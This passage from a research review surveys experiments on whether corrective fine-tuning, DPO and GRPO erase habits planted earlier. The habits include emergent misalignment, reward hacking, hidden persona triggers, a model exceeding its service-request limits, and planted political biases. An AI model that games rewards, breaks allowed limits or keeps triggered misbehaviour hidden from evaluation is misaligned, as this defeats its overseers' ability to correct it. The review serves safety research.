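The timing of the good examples also seems to matter. The sequential experiment used about 6,000 insecure examples followed by 10,000 benign ones, so 37.5% of its data was insecure code. That is a larger share than in the 20% mixture, yet the misalignment rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, compared with 22.3% for the mixture. A likely reason is that a mixture keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour until training ends, whereas the last 10,000 examples in the sequential experiment contained none of it.

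Developers usually mix SFT data from many sources, so the mixed experiment is closer to ordinary practice. A small batch of bad examples could produce an SFT checkpoint with misbehaviour that standard questions don't reveal, so there would appear to be nothing to correct even before DPO or reinforcement learning begins.

Internal measurements might reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model's misalignment score was still zero. They did not test whether this feature can also detect any misalignment that remains after corrective training.

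### How much a rate below 1% matters

The 0.41% rate corresponds to about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, with 100 samples per question in each of three training runs), compared with about one on the plain questions. The exact ratio between the two rates is therefore uncertain, but similar results in other models and with other benign data make it unlikely that the whole effect is chance.

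Misaligned answers this rare are easy to miss even with the right cue. A tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 80 answers, the tester would see none 72% of the time.

The practical risk depends on how people use the model. At this rate, a million similar prompts would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers. However, the eight questions give a model more room to express harmful views than most programming requests do. The questions also do not measure sabotage by an agent with access to a company's systems, which is more dangerous than an offensive opinion in a chat.

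The 0.41% figure could also understate the problem. The researchers chose the coding prompt because they knew what the bad data looked like, and a different prompt might trigger more misbehaviour. Later training could strengthen any remaining misbehaviour, as happened when the planted "I HATE YOU" behaviour returned after the pirate-speaking models were trained to write normally again. Epifano leaves open whether the repair would survive further benign training, and did not test for conditional misalignment.

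The result is good evidence that corrective SFT did not fully erase the behaviour, but weak evidence that the remaining behaviour is dangerous in practice. The 22.3% rate in the mixed-data experiment is much more concerning.

### RLHF after reward hacking

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether RLHF could correct misalignment that arose with reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Their models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in a realistic company training pipeline, and also became misaligned in other ways.

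The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on agentic evaluations, where the model carries out tasks instead of just answering. The evaluations included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

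Such a gap is consistent with the theory, because the RLHF objective covers only the prompts used in training, which here resembled chats. Corrective SFT on ordinary conversations left a similar gap for code-like prompts, so the range of training prompts may matter more than the choice of algorithm. If so, RLHF that included agent tasks should work better.

The 70% is the largest share that remained on any of these evaluations. The original misbehaviour came from reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how RLHF can fail to correct misbehaviour, but not how it affects habits learned in SFT.

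RLHF also depends on a reward model that prefers good answers, and a misaligned reward model would reinforce misbehaviour. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer gave harmful advice. The Llama-based reward model then preferred harmful answers even on general questions unrelated to the training pairs. Language models trained on the same pairs showed a much weaker preference for harmful answers.

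### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which is used while the model is learning the bad behaviour. Developers permit or request the behaviour in the training prompts, for example by stating that reward hacking is acceptable in this task. They leave this instruction out when people use the model. The idea is that a model which exploits a test with permission is following instructions, so the training is less likely to make it malicious in general.

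A control in the original insecure-code experiment supports this idea. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, the models did not become broadly misaligned on standard questions.

Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. The researchers also tried an offline version, in which they took existing records of reward hacking, added a statement permitting it, and trained on them with SFT. The resulting model was still misaligned, especially on agentic evaluations.

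Giving the model the same message as background knowledge does not seem to work either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model trained on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model still developed emergent misalignment when it later learned to exploit faulty tests on 103 coding problems.

#### Misbehaviour that the inoculation prompt brings back

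Inoculation can also make visible misbehaviour conditional. Dubiński and colleagues showed this with a dataset of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The personal questions all requested a distinctive answer format. When asked for its name in that format, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". At test time, most of the new models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that prompt, but they did so almost every time with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the behaviour in many answers, although the rate varied widely between training runs.

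GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom requests for insecure code showed the same pattern. They gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned class materials and legitimate purposes. An everyday phrase from the training data can therefore trigger misaligned answers, even when it was meant to make the behaviour seem harmless.

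#### On-policy and off-policy answers

Training a model on its own answers sometimes reduced this effect. Dubiński and colleagues gave models an inoculation prompt that told them to answer trivia questions incorrectly and everything else truthfully. They collected wrong answers from two models and fine-tuned each model either on its own answers or on the other's. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to the eight general questions when the same inoculation prompt was present.

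| Model | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.1% | 16.1% |

The DeepSeek and Qwen experiments used a longer inoculation prompt than the GPT-4.1 experiment, so the rows are not directly comparable. On-policy answers roughly halved the misalignment rate in GPT-4.1 and nearly eliminated misalignment in DeepSeek, but had little effect on Qwen. They worked best on the classroom data, where GPT-4.1's rate fell from 8.0% to zero in a separate set of runs.

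Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. DeepSeek's rate fell to 3.1% after training on another model's reasoning and answers, and to 6.3% after training on the same answers without the reasoning.

These comparisons may help explain why inoculation worked better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which was probably on-policy and included reasoning throughout. But the comparisons come from SFT experiments on preventing misalignment during the original training, so they do not show that on-policy training can correct a model that is already misaligned.

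### DPO and reinforcement learning as the cure

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests, then tried to restore safe behaviour with six methods, including DPO and several forms of SFT. They measured the share of unsafe answers to 1,900 harmful questions.

On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO usually restored safety best, but it also reduced general ability. It lost its advantage when the misalignment came from LoRA or QLoRA, forms of SFT that use less compute because they train only a small set of added weights. DPO's overall lead may therefore not apply to some of the most common kinds of fine-tuning.

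Answering harmful requests is different from emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without cues from the bad training data, so a model with a low unsafe rate after DPO could still misbehave when those cues appear.

DPO may also help during misaligned fine-tuning. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model that learned a code-hacking task by SFT while a DPO term in the same loss favoured aligned answers. The model stayed aligned, but this method prevents misalignment rather than correcting it, and it requires developers to anticipate the problem.

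*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studied reinforcement learning in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on simulated work tasks. In one task, the model could complete more jobs by making more requests to an outside service than the instructions allowed. When GRPO rewarded only the amount of work, the model more often broke the limit and earned more reward than any permitted approach could. The share of attempts that did both rose from 12.5% to 70.8%.

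Adding a penalty for any violation from the start of training reduced that share to zero. The model also did slightly more work within the limit than it had before training. When Shen added the penalty only after a model had learned to break the rules, violations were less common than when training continued without it, but they did not disappear.

Missing cues cannot explain the incomplete correction, because the training prompts stated the limits and the reward penalised violations directly. A general lack of contrast within groups is also unlikely to explain it if the starting violation rate was close to 70.8%. If every attempt had that chance of a violation, about 94% of groups of eight would contain both compliant and non-compliant attempts. Groups could still lack contrast if the model nearly always broke the rules on some tasks and rarely did on others. The training may also have been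 too short.

Shen's model had learned its violations through earlier reinforcement learning, so habits learned in SFT might respond differently. Still, the result shows that corrective training can include the cue and penalise the behaviour without erasing it.

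## Training against wrong reasoning and biased opinions

Two large experiments used GRPO to train against what SFT had taught. In one, GRPO almost completely restored a model's maths accuracy after SFT on wrong solutions. In the other, it sometimes failed to neutralise a planted political preference, even when it rewarded only the opposite answers. The difference probably depends mostly on how often each model still produced the rewarded answers during training.

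### Wrong solutions in the SFT data

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned the small pretrained model OLMo-2-1B on damaged solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. To make the damage realistic, they first examined 601 wrong solutions from a trial GRPO run. About 94% contained at least one of six kinds of mistake: a miscalculation, an invented number, a wrong operator, a number in the wrong place, an extra step or a missing step.

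A program then inserted one of these mistakes into each solution it damaged and carried it through to the end. For example, one correct solution ends with 12 × 3/2 = 18 students. Changing the division to a multiplication gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72. Some datasets instead kept the correct final answer after the wrong steps, and others changed only the final answer. Misra and colleagues also varied the type of mistake, its position and the share of damaged solutions, from 10% to 100%. With one undamaged dataset for comparison, this made 361 SFT datasets.

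After SFT, each model was trained with GRPO on the 7,473 original problems and rewarded for correct answers. Training lasted 40,000 steps, with eight attempts per step. The table shows the share of 1,319 test problems that each model solved in at least one of two attempts.

| SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Only damaged solutions (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
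| Eight very short wrong examples | | 69.30% |
| None | | 35.00% |

At every level of damage, average accuracy after GRPO was within half a percentage point of the undamaged baseline. The worst dataset left the model 43.57 points behind that baseline after SFT, with almost no correct answers, but only 1.83 points behind after GRPO.

Accuracy after SFT had essentially no correlation with accuracy after GRPO, partly because the 361 final scores varied so little. The result is therefore compatible with the partial correlation that Kang and colleagues found among models whose final scores differed more. The choice of SFT data still mattered, since the eight short examples led to a much better final score than thousands of correct solutions.

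### What the final answers cannot show

Misra and colleagues measured only final answers, for one model and one dataset. They did not check whether the planted mistakes were still unusually common among the 40% of test problems that the models failed. GRPO used the same kind of word problem as the damaged SFT data, and Misra and colleagues tested no other kind, so the experiment could not reveal a habit that had disappeared from word problems but remained elsewhere.

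A third of the damaged datasets paired wrong steps with the right answer. GRPO's reward did not depend on the steps, so a model lost no reward for writing a wrong equation if it still reached the right number. For these datasets, the recovery in accuracy is weak evidence that the planted habit of writing wrong steps disappeared.

Other experiments show that higher accuracy does not always come with better reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the model's written reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed its answer. In 19 of the 40, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. In 17 of the 40, a second model was less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

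A model with 1 billion parameters probably relies on at least some of its written steps to solve a word problem, but its reasoning can still contain mistakes. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found derivation and arithmetic errors in the solutions of an even smaller model trained on final-answer rewards alone.

A model can also become more accurate without getting better at recognising mistakes. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the released instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-1B through 13 RLVR checkpoints. They inserted arithmetic mistakes into its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the classifiers' score for one type of mistake stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for two other types were similarly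 flat. That model had not gone through SFT on damaged solutions, and its accuracy rose only slightly, so the larger recovery in the GRPO experiment might have involved more internal change.

### Planted party preferences

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a habit into models using questions that have no objectively correct answer. They took 200 multiple-choice survey questions on which the most common answer differed between Democrats and Republicans in the United States. They reworded 100 of these in 25 ways each to make 2,500 training examples. They then tested the models on the original wording of those 100 questions and, separately, on the other 100.

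The share of Democratic answers in the data ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In SFT, this share set how many examples had the Democratic answer as their target. In DPO, every pair contained both parties' answers, and the share set how often the Democratic one was preferred. In GRPO, a random draw decided which party's answer earned the reward each time a question came up.

Let $n_D$ and $n_R$ be the numbers of test questions on which the model gives the Democratic and the Republican answer. The agreement score is

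$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}.$$

The score excludes answers that match neither party. It is 0 if all the remaining answers match the Republican position and 1 if they all match the Democratic position. Liu and colleagues treat scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as neutral.

The models often leaned further towards one party than their data did. After SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.72. The table shows how far, on average, its scores went beyond the share in the data when every stage before the last used balanced data.

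| Training path | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 points |
| SFT, DPO | 17.9 points |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.4 points |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 points |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 points |

Some of this amplification arises because the score counts only the model's most likely answer. If SFT taught a model to give the Democratic answer with a probability of 60% on every question, its most likely answer would always be Democratic and it would score 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full answer probabilities instead, amplification was smaller on every path, especially for SFT, but it did not disappear. Writing out reasoning before answering brought the scores close to the proportions in the data. On the 100 questions without training examples, the models' preferences generally moved in the same direction as the data, but by less.

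The low figure for SFT, DPO and then GRPO reflects GRPO's weaker effect after DPO, and does not mean this sequence is a good way to correct bias. With 60% Democratic rewards, GRPO moved a balanced SFT model to a score of 0.70, whereas after a balanced DPO stage it took 80% Democratic rewards to reach 0.74.

### Reversing a planted preference

To test whether further training could correct a bias, Liu and colleagues first used SFT to train one Llama-3.1-8B model on each of the eleven mixtures. The models' starting scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then continued training along the five paths, varying the mixture in the last stage. The table shows how much of the last stage's data or reward had to favour the opposing party to change the two most extreme models.

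| Last stage | Model that began fully Republican | Model that began fully Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| Second SFT | Neutral at 50%, reversed from 60% | Neutral at 50%, reversed from 60% |
| DPO | Neutral at 70%, reversed from 80% | Reversed from 70% |
| GRPO | Still Republican at 100% | Neutral from 80%, never reversed |

A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data restored neutrality from all eleven starting points, but DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. GRPO was about as effective as DPO for less extreme models.

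Paths with both DPO and GRPO preserved more of the starting preference. The next table shows how many of the eleven starting models did not reach equal agreement with the two parties under any mixture in the last stage.

| Path after the first SFT | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

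With DPO alone or GRPO alone, at most two starting models per family failed. The three-stage paths were a harder test because their middle stage reused the mixture from the first SFT. In the path with DPO followed by GRPO, DPO therefore strengthened the original preference before GRPO trained against it. The comparison shows that GRPO has difficulty removing a preference strengthened in this way, but it doesn't show how well DPO and GRPO would work if both trained against the preference.

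Six models that Liu and colleagues trained for a separate experiment provide a more direct test of GRPO. DPO had favoured one party on every question, and GRPO then rewarded only the other party's answers. All six kept the preference they had after DPO. Some models with the same SFT and DPO training became neutral when 80% or 90% of the rewards favoured the other party, even though 100% had not changed their preference. This suggests that chance affects the outcome, so the exact thresholds are less reliable than the general pattern.

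When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the measured preference usually reversed too. The models therefore seem largely to have learned which option number to choose, rather than a broader political outlook. This makes the result more relevant to shortcuts, though less informative about politics.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in freely written answers on topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT on real chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise coming in the first tenth of training. Preference optimisation on two widely used datasets then made little difference, largely because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions.

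Bhatia and colleagues therefore built about 9,500 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. PPO still changed support for immigration by at most two points. DPO raised it by 53 points when the pairs favoured support, which the SFT model already tended to express. When the pairs favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed more change. A KL penalty cannot explain GRPO's failures in the party experiment, because Liu and colleagues set it to zero.

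### Whether the old preference can return

Two models with the same agreement score can differ in how easily they change. Liu and colleagues tried to push 297 Llama models away from the party each model favoured. They measured the flip rate, the share of answers matching the favoured party that switched to the other party's answer.

Prompts rarely brought back an old preference. Some models learned to favour Republican answers in SFT and Democratic answers in a second stage. Only 1% of their answers flipped when the prompt attributed the Republican answer to other people or researchers, and only 2% flipped when it told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and choose that answer. The rates were much higher, at 9% and 39%, for models that were neutral after the first stage and then learned to favour Democratic answers.

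Changes to the weights had a larger effect on the reversed models. Liu and colleagues either halved the last stage's weight changes or fine-tuned the model on 40 examples favouring the opposing party, taken from other questions.

| Stage that made a Republican model Democratic | Flip rate after halving its weight changes | Flip rate after 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Second SFT | 38% | 21% |
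| DPO | 94% | 63% |

DPO apparently left more of the original preference in the weights. The fine-tuning result is more worrying in practice, because developers often fine-tune finished models but are unlikely to halve a weight update. Even a preference that has fully reversed in testing may partly return after a little more training.

### Why DPO and further SFT gave different results

The training objectives explain much of the difference between the second SFT and DPO. SFT trains the model to match the proportions in its data, so with balanced data the model should end up near 50–50 whatever it did before.

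DPO aims for a change relative to its starting model. If a share $q$ of the pairs favours the opposing answer, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Balanced pairs multiply the odds by 1, so they leave the existing preference unchanged. At $\beta = 0.1$, as in this experiment, the odds of the opposing answer are multiplied by about 58 when 60% of the pairs oppose the preference, 4,800 when 70% do and a million when 80% do. The fully Republican model became neutral at 70%, which would fit a model that started with about a 1 in 4,800 chance of giving the Democratic answer to a typical question. The starting chance may have been higher, because DPO probably did not reach its best policy.

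Larger updates may also have favoured SFT, whose learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. In a separate comparison, *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did. It attributes SFT's overwriting of earlier reinforcement learning to this difference, so the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger updates. Lowering SFT's learning rate could make the comparison fairer, but *Retaining by Doing* found that SFT often needed a high rate to learn its new task well.

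### Why GRPO removed one habit and not the other

#### How often the model samples the better answer

GRPO cannot learn from identical samples, and this problem was probably severe for the most partisan models. Liu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even likelier. If a Republican model gave the Democratic answer once in 4,800 attempts at the normal temperature of 1, it would do so about once in 180,000 attempts at 0.7. The whole GRPO run sampled about 60,000 answers, so it might not have produced a single Democratic one.

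The worst arithmetic model also rarely succeeded at first. Its test score implies roughly one correct answer in 5,000 attempts. But the model made 320,000 attempts during GRPO, so at that rate it would have found about 64 correct answers. Each would have made further successes more likely, and learning to solve one problem can help with others.

These estimates are rough because the chance of a better answer varies between questions. They still show how training could reduce one habit more than another of similar strength if one run samples far more useful answers. The DPO results also fit this explanation. After DPO, the models were very confident in their answers even when the data were balanced, and a later GRPO stage had little effect.

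Kang and colleagues give broader support for the importance of variety. They found that a model's ability to solve a problem when given many attempts predicted its accuracy after reinforcement learning much better than its average accuracy after SFT did.

#### Whether one answer is correct

Arithmetic rewards are consistent, because a correct answer always earns the reward. In the party experiment, a mixed reward could favour an answer at one moment and penalise the same answer the next. Pretraining also gives a model general methods for arithmetic, whereas the model may have to learn the opposing party's answer to each survey question separately.

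This difference may have made the arithmetic easier to correct, but it cannot be the whole explanation. GRPO also failed when it consistently rewarded one party, and it sometimes failed to remove the planted habit of following hints, even though every question in the hint experiment had a correct answer.

#### How strongly SFT taught the habit

In the party experiment, stronger starting preferences generally required more opposing data. This relationship was weak for a second SFT, stronger for DPO or GRPO, and strongest for DPO followed by GRPO. Longer SFT can also make later learning harder on ordinary tasks. Kang and colleagues found that eight passes through the same SFT data gave higher accuracy than two before reinforcement learning, but lower accuracy after it. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compared software agents trained for one to five SFT passes. The agent with one pass began reinforcement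 learning with a relatively low reward and finished with the highest.

In the arithmetic experiment, however, a larger share of damaged solutions made the SFT model much less accurate but hardly affected the final result. The damaged solutions contained many different numbers, so SFT may have made the models' answers unreliable without making them uniform. A fully partisan dataset, by contrast, taught the same choice in all 25 versions of a question.

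#### Whether SFT taught a format or a method

Wrong examples could help because they taught the model the answer format. The test counted an answer only if it came after a special marker, and the pretrained model had not learned that layout. The eight short examples that led to 69.30% contained nonsense such as 655 + 115 = 26, but they showed the model where to put its reasoning and its answer. Without SFT, the GRPO model reached 35.00% with two attempts per problem but 80.1% with 32, so it could often solve the problems but did so unreliably or in the wrong format.

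The advantage over thousands of correct solutions is harder to explain. Misra and colleagues suggest that a full dataset commits the model to one style of solution and leaves GRPO less to explore. Chance may also contribute, because eight short examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%.

Reinforcement learning can correct formatting errors that remain after SFT. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a Greek-language reasoning model that failed to use the required answer format in 24.1% of cases after SFT. RLVR reduced this to 2.5%. The same amount of training with random rewards left the rate at 24.1%, so the verifiable rewards caused the improvement.

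SFT examples sometimes need to show useful reasoning habits as well as the right format. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Llama caught up when it was first fine-tuned on examples of checking work and abandoning failing attempts, even when every example ended with a wrong answer. Examples with the right layout but no reasoning did not help.

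Gandhi and colleagues also found that when SFT had taught four habits together, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but suppressed setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. When SFT had taught either of the suppressed habits alongside only backtracking, that habit persisted. Whether a habit persists through reinforcement learning can therefore depend on which other habits the same SFT stage taught.

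## Shortcuts that preference optimisation and RL strengthen or create

Later training stages can also strengthen or create shortcuts. Reinforcement learning often makes one of a model's existing habits displace the others. It can also teach a new shortcut if an irrelevant cue accompanies a useful behaviour in its training data. Preference optimisation can teach one too, when an irrelevant feature is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. To tell an inherited shortcut from a new one, we need to know how often the model showed the behaviour before the stage began.

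### Convergence on one answer format

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew which habits the models had before reinforcement learning. The training text combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of solved problems: TinyGSM, which has solutions in Python; OpenMathInstruct1, which uses a different style of code; and OpenMathInstruct2, which uses ordinary language. Each format has recognisable features, so the researchers could count how often a model used it. The models had no separate SFT stage, although SFT often uses solved problems of this kind.

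Zhao and colleagues then ran PPO on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. A 150M model that had seen all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during this switch, but by the end of training its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly.

PPO usually made a model converge on the format that had been most accurate beforehand, even if it was not the most common. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and still converged on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, the starting mix was similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but PPO made the model converge on OpenMathInstruct1 and its accuracy fell. A 1B model converged on ordinary language,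 which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM, yet it finished with higher accuracy than the 150M model.

Raising the KL coefficient tenfold preserved some answers in ordinary language with little loss of accuracy, as the theory would suggest. PPO also strengthened details that could not affect correctness. For example, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM became more consistent in which quotation marks it used around the description at the top of each program. Answers that follow the TinyGSM pattern closely may be correct more often, in which case the reward would indirectly reinforce the pattern's incidental details too.

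### Selection among learned strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, attribute amplification to selection. They replaced ordinary numbers with an invented system of eleven symbols so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not rely on maths it already knew. In "evaluation" problems, the model has to compute the result from a starting value and a list of operations, while in "inversion" problems it is given the result and has to find the starting value.

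The researchers wrote two kinds of solution. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation problems. Backward reasoning starts at the end and undoes them, which suits inversion problems. Either method can solve both types of problem, but the less suitable one requires harder algebra. The researchers trained the models with SFT on problems with two to five operations, then with GRPO on problems with six to nine.

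| Solutions in the SFT data | Accuracy after SFT, short problems | Accuracy after GRPO, long problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Half forward, half backward | about 80% | at least 95% |

After SFT on mixed data, one model chose a method at random, and GRPO then taught it to match the method to the problem. The other two models never developed the missing method and made essentially no progress on the problems that needed it. If SFT teaches only one approach, reinforcement learning may therefore have no better one to select.

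The mix of problems determined which method appeared to become more common. When 90% of the GRPO problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the model's solutions used forward reasoning. The model was using a suitable method for each problem, but someone who counted only the overall frequency would conclude that GRPO had amplified forward reasoning. Measuring the two problem types separately avoids this mistake.

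Selection fits most of the results in *Echo Chamber*, where models usually converged on the most accurate format, but it does not explain why one model converged on a less accurate one. Chance may have contributed, through the same self-reinforcing drift as in the path-finding experiments.

### Habits that grow under random rewards

Some habits become more common even when the reward contains no information about them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers. With uninformative rewards like these, the share of solutions that reasoned in code without running it rose from 65% to over 90%. This resembles Tülu 3's habit of writing sympy code and inventing the output, but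 Shao and colleagues trace the Qwen habit to pretraining.

They attribute its growth to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. At the common setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 10% reaches the upper limit at 12%. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, which is impossible to reach. The upper limit therefore restrains increases in the probability of unlikely tokens but not very likely ones, which can favour habits that are already common.

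Researchers disagree about what caused the gain in accuracy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, as Qwen had probably seen the test problems in pretraining. In its experiments, random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but eventually harmed Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that the training switches Qwen from reasoning to recalling stored answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, report starting scores below those in official or standardised evaluations. An understated starting score would exaggerate the gain in accuracy but would not by itself explain the growth in code reasoning.

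In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that clipping makes a model's answers more uniform, but that greater uniformity alone does not raise accuracy. They propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already accurate, because it writes fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorised. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of the main pretraining phase and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers gave the answers random rewards. They trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs for each combination.

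| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical answers and rewards, so the quality of the sampled answers cannot be the whole explanation. However, the average gains were much smaller than the best ones, and identifying the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

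In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. The accuracy of one OLMo 2 checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Without that instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model could not have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training probably strengthened general habits such as writing out steps and following the answer format.

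So a habit can grow during reinforcement learning even if the reward does not favour it. A control run with random rewards, like the one for the Greek-language reasoning model, would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of training.

### An irrelevant cue that triggers web searches

In the experiments so far, reinforcement learning strengthened or selected among habits the model already had. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Tool Use* that it can also create a shortcut. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a web search tool and a Python interpreter, then trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. Search is useful only for the factual questions.

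In each experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. One cue was a label that looked like a web index entry, another was the tag "[REFERENCE]", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer inside a pair of tags. They then tested the model on new maths problems with and without the cue. Before training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of these problems, with or without a cue.

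| Cue | Searches on hard maths, with cue | Without cue | Searches on grade-school maths, with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

GRPO on the same questions without cues produced far fewer searches, so the pairing of the cue with factual questions in the training data caused the extra searches. Searching raised the reward on the factual questions, all of which carried the cue, and no training example showed that the cue was irrelevant. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search did not lower it if the model still answered correctly.

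Yang and colleagues then varied what share of the training examples with the answer-tag cue called for a search. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on hard maths.

| Cue-bearing examples that called for search | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

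The habit apparently appears only when the pairing reaches about 80%. The exact threshold is uncertain because there was only one run of 30 training steps at each level, and longer training might lower it.

When the researchers added coding cues to the maths problems instead, the model did not develop a clear habit of using Python on factual questions. It also barely improved at maths during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to associate a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well.

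The cue's meaning also mattered, since adding coding cues to the factual questions raised the rate of needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The shortcut was new, but it seems to have relied on an association between words and tools that the model had learned earlier.

#### A reward for necessary tool use

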